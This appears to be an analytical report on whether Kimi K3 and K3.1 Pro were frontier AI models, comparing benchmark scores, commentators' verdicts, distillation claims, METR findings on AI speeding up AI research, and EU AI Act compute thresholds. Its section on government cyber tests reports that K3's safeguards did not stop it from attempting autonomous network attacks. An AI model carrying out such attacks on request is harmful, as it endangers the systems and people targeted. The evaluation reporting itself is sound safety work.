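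In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to get carried away or judge K3 only by its relative strengths. He thought it was at least four months behind the best closed models and guessed six. He expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, and objected to calling any model an undisputed frontier model based on benchmarks alone. He also noted that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, which would make K3 impressive but not a sudden leap.

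Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, agreed that K3 was very good and about where he would have expected it to be. Mowshowitz quotes his complaint that people were drawing quick conclusions from benchmarks the best models had nearly mastered, instead of testing K3 on very hard problems. A model several months behind the leaders can seem like a major advance to someone who hasn't followed their progress.

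Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, tried K3 on coding tasks and found it "pretty much on par with the best public models of Q1 2026", which implies a gap of three and a half to six and a half months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked at the base model instead. He used maths problems that a model has to solve without writing out any reasoning, because later training is less able to make up for a weak base on such problems. By this measure, K3's base model was about halfway between those of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly eight months behind.

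| Who | Gap | Main evidence | Is K3 at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | None, or a few weeks | Arena rankings and price | Yes |
| Lambert | 3–5 months | Several rankings | Yes |
| Ball | 3.5–6.5 months (implied) | His own coding sessions | No, "sub-frontier" |
| scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months | Preliminary ECI | In coding, but not overall |
| Mowshowitz | At least 4, probably 6 months | Benchmarks and users' reports | No |
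| Greenblatt | About 8 months | Base model only | No verdict reported |

### Whether interests explain the verdicts

Lambert argued that many commentators had clear incentives to play down the best open models, and mentioned Ball's employer, OpenAI, while discussing Ball's views. OpenAI stands to lose if customers can get similar results from a model they can download. But Ball's estimate is in line with estimates from people outside the company, and some of his colleagues were more enthusiastic about K3 than he was. One OpenAI employee called it "a true open-weights frontier model". Another, who posts as roon, thought it was at least on par with the public frontier models, though he expected people to find it less useful in practice than its scores suggested.

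Lambert is sympathetic to open models and to Moonshot. He used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, and he wrote admiringly about Moonshot's culture after meeting some of its staff in China. Mowshowitz claims that many people want to hear that China has caught up, because they favour open models, dislike OpenAI and Anthropic, or oppose regulation. He worries about the risks of releasing powerful models openly, which could in principle lead him to overrate K3, or to underrate it because a weaker model would be less dangerous. Moonshot's financial interest is the most direct. According to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites, the company told investors after the release that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

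This is a reason to give outside tests more weight than anyone's impressions of K3, though it doesn't settle how good the model was. The outside tests mostly support a gap of a few months.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. Their estimates overlap between four and five months, and they agree on the ranking. Mowshowitz reads the preliminary ECI as placing K3 behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX. He doesn't call K3 a frontier model because he defines the frontier as the level of the best closed models. Lambert uses the word more loosely, for a model that competes with them.

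Most of this disagreement would disappear if everyone used the same written definition. The Frontier Model Forum's rule compares a model with models that have been in wide use for at least a year, and K3 would almost certainly pass, even if it was eight months behind. Under the strict reading of the Seoul commitments, a model has to match or exceed the most advanced models, and Moonshot's concession about Fable 5 and Sol would rule K3 out. If the test is an overall score within 5 points of the leader's, K3 passes on the Artificial Analysis index, where it was 3 points behind Fable 5, but the result is too close to call on the ECI, where it was about 5 points behind and its score is uncertain.

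The result of the single-domain test depends on how finely one divides the domains. K3 led in front-end coding, where appearance counts for a lot, but not in coding as a whole, since Fable 5 beat it on five of Moonshot's eight coding benchmarks. Someone who treats front-end work as an important domain in its own right can call K3 a frontier model based on Arena's ranking. If the domain is software engineering, K3 was near the top but not first, and whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one interprets a tie.

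People also disagreed about facts, including how far K3's benchmark results overstated its usefulness. One early user quoted by Mowshowitz thought K3 belonged in the top three with Sol and Fable 5 for everything from coding to writing. Another found it near the frontier in code, especially design, but much further away in writing and obscure knowledge. A third said K3 consistently got only 70 to 90% of the way to what he wanted. These reports are a small and unrepresentative sample, because Moonshot's servers were overloaded at the time and many people couldn't get a response.

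Another factual dispute was over distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Fable 5, and alleged that the company had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. Lambert thought distillation had made a relatively small contribution at most. Mowshowitz thought it was clearly part of the explanation but not close to all of it. He cited users who found that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, about one time in ten by one user's count. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude models, but it doesn't show how much that text improved K3. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, which limits how much Moonshot could have learned from that model.

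Distillation doesn't affect whether K3 was a frontier model, because a model's abilities are the same however it acquired them. It matters more for whether Moonshot is a frontier lab and what it could do next, since copying stronger models doesn't help a company overtake them. Moonshot says changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into capability. If that is accurate, much of the progress came from the company's own work.

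The choice of words also had political consequences. According to an Axios report quoted by Mowshowitz, K3's success revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Mowshowitz worried that officials would act on the claim that America had lost its lead, as he thinks they did after earlier Chinese releases.

### The joint government cyber tests

On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published preliminary results from tests of K3's hacking abilities, and they updated the results in August. They concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the best recent models in this area, but above GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

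Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one of the tests, ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores. The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

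| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Full code execution, the most severe outcome, lets an attacker take over the target. K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 tasks, which is unlikely to be just bad luck. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 only about 5% of the time, so K3's true success rate was probably below 7%, compared with nearly 50% for the leaders.

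The results were less one-sided in the network test, where K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these tasks. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

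Critics objected to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack. K3 tends to use a lot of tokens, so it may have run out before it had done its best. The critics added that the limit counted text the model had already processed and was reusing, which makes the real allowance much smaller than it sounds. This is a fair criticism of the network result, but it does less to explain K3's larger gap on ExploitBench, for which the report mentions no such limit.

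UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is more uncertain than their estimates for other models. They also tested the closed American models without safeguards, as CAISI did when it assessed GLM-5.2, which makes the gap between those models and K3 larger than an ordinary user would find.

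Private tests gave mixed results. One security benchmark that Mowshowitz cites put K3 a tier below Sol and similar to GPT-5.5, while another tester found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at hacking, because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, which keeps that material out of any training data collected from Claude. That would fit the accusation against Moonshot, but a model could also be weak at hacking because its developer hadn't trained it for that.

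K3 was well short of the frontier in the cyber capability tests, but it could still have been dangerous. It was the most capable open-weight model UK AISI and CAISI had tested for hacking, and once Moonshot released the weights, nobody could take them back. Under the danger-based definition from Anderljung and colleagues, a regulator would have to assess how much harm K3 could enable, which can't be determined from its distance behind the leading models.

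### Later results and Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3's position slipped over the following months, partly because newer models arrived and partly because the tests became harder. Schock (2026) reports in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* that by October it had 44 points on the Artificial Analysis index. This put it below Counterpoint Research's cutoff of 50, although the model hadn't changed. Sol had 47 and Fable 5 had 50 on a slightly earlier release of the same index version, so K3 had lost about 1 point relative to Sol and 3 relative to Fable 5. K3 scored 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, less than half the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This fits Mowshowitz's expectation that it would look weaker on less familiar work, but it isn't a clean test because both rivals came out after K3.

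Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot also deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A low score on a hacking test would therefore no longer be good evidence of what the underlying model could learn to do.

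At first, K3.1 Pro looked like a much stronger candidate for the frontier than K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on the index, 11 more than K3, and ranks it fourth among 215 models. It was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier.

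Four days later, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index. Opus 5.5 still had 58 points, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46, widening the gap from 3 points to 12. If the overall test allowed a margin of 5 points, K3.1 Pro would have passed on 23 October and failed on 27 October.

The published scores show where the 12 points came from. The first two columns of scores are from Artificial Analysis (2026), except K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode result, which is from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). The last column is each difference multiplied by the test's weight in the index.

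| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |

These four tests, all new or revised in version 5, together account for about 11.5 of the 12 points, so the other five must roughly cancel out. Most of the gap came from science and general knowledge, as one might expect of a model that is better at coding and office work than at everything else, but about a quarter came from coding. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points lower than K3.1 Pro on the whole index but beat it on FrontierCode with 28%.

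On the index's other coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro came first with 67%. In Moonshot's own run, it scored 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the two were effectively tied. A supporter of the single-domain test could cite the index's Terminal-Bench result to call K3.1 Pro a frontier model in coding, and an opponent could cite the same index's FrontierCode score from the same day to deny it.

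杨 emphasises that the new version relies more on private tests. This may partly explain K3.1 Pro's fall, but doesn't seem to fully explain it, since K3 did well on the private AA-Briefcase in July. The new tests are also harder and include more science. Another possibility is that more post-training helped with the kinds of task Moonshot practised but couldn't make up for a base model that, if Greenblatt was right, had been eight months behind in July. The low score on HLE-Diamond, half of which tests knowledge, is consistent with that.

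The company's other scale, the Progress Index, makes K3.1 Pro look closer. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that K3.1 Pro matched the level of a closed American model from 93 days earlier. It also puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the main index. That figure seems to leave out Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in November. If K3.1 Pro's score is still 46, it is now 19 points behind the leader.

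## Does a lead in coding show frontier capability?

Much of the disagreement over Kimi K3 was about what "frontier" means, but each side also has arguments for its definition. Supporters of the single-domain test argue that coding is valuable to buyers and to AI research. Supporters of the overall test reply that a lead in one domain is easy to manufacture and misread. Both sides also make assumptions about how closely coding skill correlates with other skills, and there is now some data on that.

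### The argument from buyers

Buyers choose a model for a particular job rather than for its average score across many. For writing software, the best coding model is the best AI available, and its physics score is irrelevant. If most customers pay for coding, a coding leader is at the frontier for most of the market.

In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, come close to arguing that a lead in coding shows frontier capability. They call coding "the most important AI capability". In April 2026 they judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "arrived at the frontier" because it was now materially better than every other model at some tasks. SemiAnalysis's engineers had used Claude almost exclusively for coding, but now switched between Claude and OpenAI's Codex depending on the task.

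That verdict doesn't help much in choosing between the tests, because GPT-5.5 passed both. It was the first public model from a new and larger base. Its Pro version set records on FrontierMath and on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and was the best American model on Epoch AI's index at the time. A model that led only in coding would better test what SemiAnalysis means by "frontier".

Buyers choose the model that is useful to them, which is often not the most capable one. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens in July 2026. None of the five came from Moonshot, whose K3 had just taken first place in front-end coding. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".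 If most customers are happy with cheaper models, their spending doesn't show which models are the most capable.

The premise about coding's share of paid use is also poorly supported. OpenRouter's figure of around half of all tokens is from November 2025 and doesn't measure spending. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Coding's share of revenue could therefore be far more or less than half.

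### Whether better coding speeds up AI research

A more ambitious argument has nothing to do with customers:

1. AI research consists largely of writing and running code.
2. A model that codes better therefore makes research faster.
3. Faster research improves models in every domain.
4. So the company with the best coding model will tend to pull ahead in everything, and a coding lead matters more than a better average.

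The most relevant evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

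The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

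METR's finding covers more than coding. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it tracks overall capability. (Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.) METR also saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each domain, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it's unclear how well it applies to messier work.

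The result therefore supports step 3, that research gains spread across domains, better than it supports step 2. METR attributes the acceleration to AI, but not specifically to its coding skill. Some arithmetic suggests that coding can't explain all of the acceleration.

Cotra starts from the claim that the overall pace of progress has doubled. Growth in training compute accounts for part of that progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to 3 times. Finding those improvements takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so a pace 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the work. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy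 ones. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Now suppose that AI speeds up only coding. If coding used to take a share c of a researcher's time and AI makes it s times faster, the researcher's overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding takes half of the time, making it 10 times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed. Faster coding alone could make the job 10 times faster only if coding had taken at least 90% of the time. Either Cotra's estimate is much too high, or the models are also helping with things like designing experiments and interpreting results.

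Thomas Kwa of METR argues that faster coding raises output only up to a limit if the rest of the job can't speed up too, although he notes that some colleagues disagree with his model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One person who replied to Kwa said that his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

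The acceleration could instead be a one-off gain from reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which could be the same gain a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025 but thinks AI assistance explains most of what is happening now, and the public data isn't enough to settle the question.

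Even if AI assistance explains all of it, the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion. It implies that a coding leader will later become strong in other domains, and the model would meet the overall test at that point. Whether this happens also depends on who owns the model. A lab with its own base models and a lot of computing power can turn better coding into better AI, while a company that makes a coding editor may not be able to. When a lab sells its best coding model, its rivals can also use it in their research.

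Davidson's account of the feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026) suggests that, for anyone who cares about this loop, how well a model does AI research is a better measure than how well it codes. In his version, the loop begins when general capability, not coding, adds to research labour, and he thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow it later. METR has begun to publish evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities also "are getting harder to measure".

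### Why a lead in one domain can mislead

Supporters of the overall test point out that a company can train a model for a chosen domain. If it does, they argue, a high score there reflects that spending and isn't evidence of frontier capability in general. Kan and colleagues report that Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 for science and maths questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam. They think it's no coincidence that Gemini 3 Pro then did far better on that benchmark.

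But this example also suggests that a company can train for broad tests, though it costs more. Humanity's Last Exam covers subjects from algebraic geometry to ballet, and evaluators have used it as a test of breadth. A skill that comes from targeted training is also still a skill, and a customer who needs a bug fixed has no reason to care how the model learned to fix it.

Luck makes the problem worse if the seller can choose the domain after seeing the results. If ten equally good models compete in ten domains and chance alone decides who leads each one, any given model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of leading at least one. Real scores in different domains aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but "leads in at least one domain" is still a weak claim. Supporters of the single-domain test can answer that everyone agreed coding was important long before any particular model came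 out. That is a good answer if they also choose the benchmark in advance. K3 led in front-end work but not in coding as a whole.

A second argument is that easy tasks make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Under the item response formula from the section on combined scores, a leader with an ability of 3 succeeds 99% of the time on a task of difficulty −2, and a follower with an ability of 1 succeeds 95% of the time. A user would need dozens of attempts to notice the difference. On a task of difficulty 3, the leader succeeds 50% of the time and the follower 12%. By April 2026, according to Kan and colleagues, the leading coding models completed most day-to-day tasks, and the engineers' complaints were mostly about style, design and speed. When models complete most ordinary coding tasks, we can't learn much from those tasks about which model is more capable.

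This seems right, but it supports using harder tests, which can still be coding tests. FrontierCode 2.0 changed the ranking of the coding models without testing other subjects, such as chemistry.

The argument for breadth is stronger when it concerns unfamiliar problems. A model trained on the usual coding tasks may fail on something new, and a wide range of tests is more likely to include something the developer didn't prepare for. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) points out that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unfamiliar to it. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also tend to get more attention, so a test can become famous as a measure of true ability partly because those models happened not to have been trained for it yet.

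### How closely coding skill goes with other skills

A lead in coding is some evidence of general capability, but the two tests can disagree because coding skill doesn't always come with equal skill elsewhere. Epoch AI has roughly measured how closely coding skill and other skills are related.

Epoch compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or maths, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank in maths almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

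That sounds like good news for anyone who wants to treat a coding lead as a sign of general capability, but a correlation of about 0.7 leaves a lot of room at the top. Suppose five models have these ranks:

| | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 3 |
| Model Q | 2 | 1 |
| Model R | 3 | 2 |
| Model S | 4 | 4 |
| Model T | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.7, yet the coding leader ranks third in maths. Adding five old models that rank sixth to tenth on both lists raises the correlation to 0.96, even though the leaders' ranks stay the same.

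Epoch's data has the same feature. The METR time horizon results it used run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any test. Epoch AI says in its newsletter that this helps explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ, such as time horizons and FrontierMath. Those two mainly test software and maths, where K3's profile was most uneven. To decide which current models are at the frontier, we need the correlation among those models, which is probably lower than 0.68.

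In 2025, Epoch analyzed what a single score leaves out. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from the five closest matches in the data. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

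The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science), 0.29 for Aider polyglot (coding), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch calls this component general capability because a model that scores high on it tends to do well across the benchmarks. Coding benchmarks contribute to it about as much as the others do.

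Epoch nicknamed the second component "Claudiness", because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. GPT-5 scored lowest.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office and software jobs | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
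| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component is better at agentic work than its general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced maths. The list has no conventional coding benchmarks, so the data doesn't show that coding is a separate skill. It does suggest that agentic work, which is a large part of what people now mean by coding, is a partly separate skill.

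This second component shouldn't be given too much weight. When Epoch compared it with components from random data of the same shape, it was only borderline significant, and all the later components looked like noise. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's models have since become very strong at maths, so the contrast between Claude and GPT may no longer hold.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so a developer who raises it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced maths.

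A coding lead would be a sign of general strength in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would mostly reflect what the developer had worked on.

Later results don't decide between the deep and contingent worlds. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on its general index, METR's time horizon and a maths index, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Either world could produce this joint improvement in software and maths, since both domains have answers that a computer can check and developers trained on both. *METR Time Horizons* also points out that labs put disproportionate effort into coding tasks. Cognition's SWE-2.1 is better evidence of transfer, because training on science and cybersecurity seemed to help it with coding. However, that is transfer from other skills to coding, and the single-domain test needs coding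 skill to be a sign of the other skills.

### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

Cybersecurity draws on coding skill but isn't the same thing, so it is a useful area for checking whether coding ability transfers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. One set of tests has 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw, with five attempts at each. The other uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. These include the 32-step attack that AISI later used on K3.

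| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| 32-step network attack | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. That range slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the cyber frontier when it came out. The Decoder reports that a separate Lyptus Research study, using 291 tasks, found open models about 5.7 months behind on offensive cyber work.

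These results support the claim that short tasks make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks was about the same at all four levels of difficulty, from technical novice to expert, but it grew when the tasks got longer. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A long task may therefore be better than a hard one for identifying a follower.

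AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The token budget also affects the results. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 10.5-hour tasks with ten million tokens but only 3.1-hour tasks with two million.

The lag in months also understates how far ahead the newest closed models were. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from before those jumps. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps, and it cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from cyber tests. If results on short cyber tasks don't fully carry over to long ones,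 inferring a model's skill at law or biology from its coding scores would be rash.

### Why some models are uneven

Commentators have offered several explanations for uneven results like K3's, which were strong in coding and office work but weak in maths and hacking. These explanations lead to different predictions about untested domains.

If distillation is the cause, a follower should be strong where the stronger model answers freely and weak where it refuses. That would fit K3's weakness at hacking, as The Decoder suggested. The explanation works less well for maths, since Claude doesn't refuse maths problems and Anthropic's best models are very good at them. It also can't explain Claude's own uneven profile in 2025, unless Anthropic was distilling another company's model.

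Targeted training explains more, including Claude's early strength as an agent, Gemini 3 Pro's jump on Humanity's Last Exam, and a follower that is strong at coding but not at maths. But it can explain almost any result after the fact, because one can always say that the developer didn't train for whatever the model is bad at. It is most convincing when the developer's priorities were publicly known beforehand, as Anthropic's were.

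Model size may also matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Kan and colleagues believe the leading closed models are meaningfully larger on both counts, but this is an estimate because their makers don't publish the figures. A larger model has more room for facts and rare patterns, so a smaller one should fall behind mainly on obscure knowledge and the hardest problems. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro lost to Claude Opus 4.7 on especially difficult Chinese writing tasks, which fits this well. A Chinese company is unlikely to have neglected Chinese writing, and it had good reason to choose tests that suited its model. Results for Cognition's small SWE-2 Flash also fit, since training closed its gap with the much larger SWE-2 on one coding benchmark but not on another.

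All three causes probably contribute, and targeted training is likely the largest. Each gives some reason to expect a model that caught up in coding to be weaker in untested domains. A follower's coding score is therefore worse evidence of general strength than the same score from a company that leads in several domains.

### Stating the status for each domain

A third position is to ask what a model is frontier at, rather than whether it is frontier overall. Capability varies by domain, any combined score depends on someone's choice of tests, and most decisions concern particular uses, so it would be more accurate to say "frontier in coding" or "five months behind in cybersecurity" than to give one verdict. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* supports this position, arguing that every measure of capability is a distorted reflection of whatever it happened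 to test. Epoch AI concedes in its FAQ that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index despite being very capable in their domain.

For some engineers at SemiAnalysis, a description of what Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each do well would be more useful than a single ranking. In a hands-on comparison, SemiAnalysis staff asked both models to build a dashboard modelled on an existing one. Claude reproduced the homepage, which GPT-5.5 left out, but made up many of the numbers and put Nvidia chips in charts about Google's chips. GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate. These engineers now use Claude to plan and start a project and Codex to solve the hard parts and fix bugs.

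The same example shows the main weakness of the per-domain position. If planning and bug-fixing count as separate domains, there is no obvious place to stop dividing, and with enough domains nearly every decent model will be frontier at something. K3, for example, would have been frontier in marketing pages. To prevent this, someone other than the seller must fix the list of domains in advance, which requires judging which domains are important, as the single-domain test does.

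Avoiding a general verdict also discards useful information. A buyer who doesn't yet know what the model will have to do needs to predict how it will perform on untested tasks, and its overall level is the best simple predictor available. Epoch's index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it is built from, though this is partly circular and the lowest correlation was only 0.46. Regulators also can't easily avoid a general verdict if a law has to apply to some models and not to others.

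The most practical version gives an overall level and separate statements for the domains that matter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, that would have meant saying that it was well behind Claude Opus 5.5 overall and on hard general questions, level with it on one coding test, and well behind on another. This is longer than "frontier", but people on both sides of the argument could accept it.

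## How laws separate frontier models from the rest

A company can describe its model's abilities domain by domain, but a law either applies to the model or doesn't. The European Union, California and New York have passed special rules for the most advanced general models. These laws rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). None of them sets a required score on a coding benchmark. A model that specializes in coding can therefore fall inside or outside the legal category depending on how much compute its training used, regardless of how well it codes.

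For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with 500 billion parameters reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after about 33 trillion.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The model must first be general-purpose, meaning it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is low, roughly what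 it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data.

The Commission makes exceptions for narrow models. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even though it produces text. Nor is one that can only write music or sharpen images. None of the Commission's examples is a coding model, but the Commission specifies in a footnote that "text" includes code. A large coding model therefore meets the rule of thumb, and its maker would have to argue that it can do only a narrow set of tasks. This would be difficult for a model built on a general-purpose base, which can usually still answer questions and write prose. Cursor's remark that Composer 2 won't help with taxes probably wouldn't be enough to show that the model is narrow.

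Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Seoul commitments use almost the same wording, and both texts leave it unclear whether Model B qualifies, since it matches the leader in coding but not in maths or science. Unlike the Seoul text, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the deadline can fall before training has finished.

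A company can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to supply the evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Model B's maker could cite the model's scores of 60 in maths and science. The Commission would weigh those against the model's coding score and how far its compute exceeded the threshold. The company's safeguards wouldn't rebut the presumption, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

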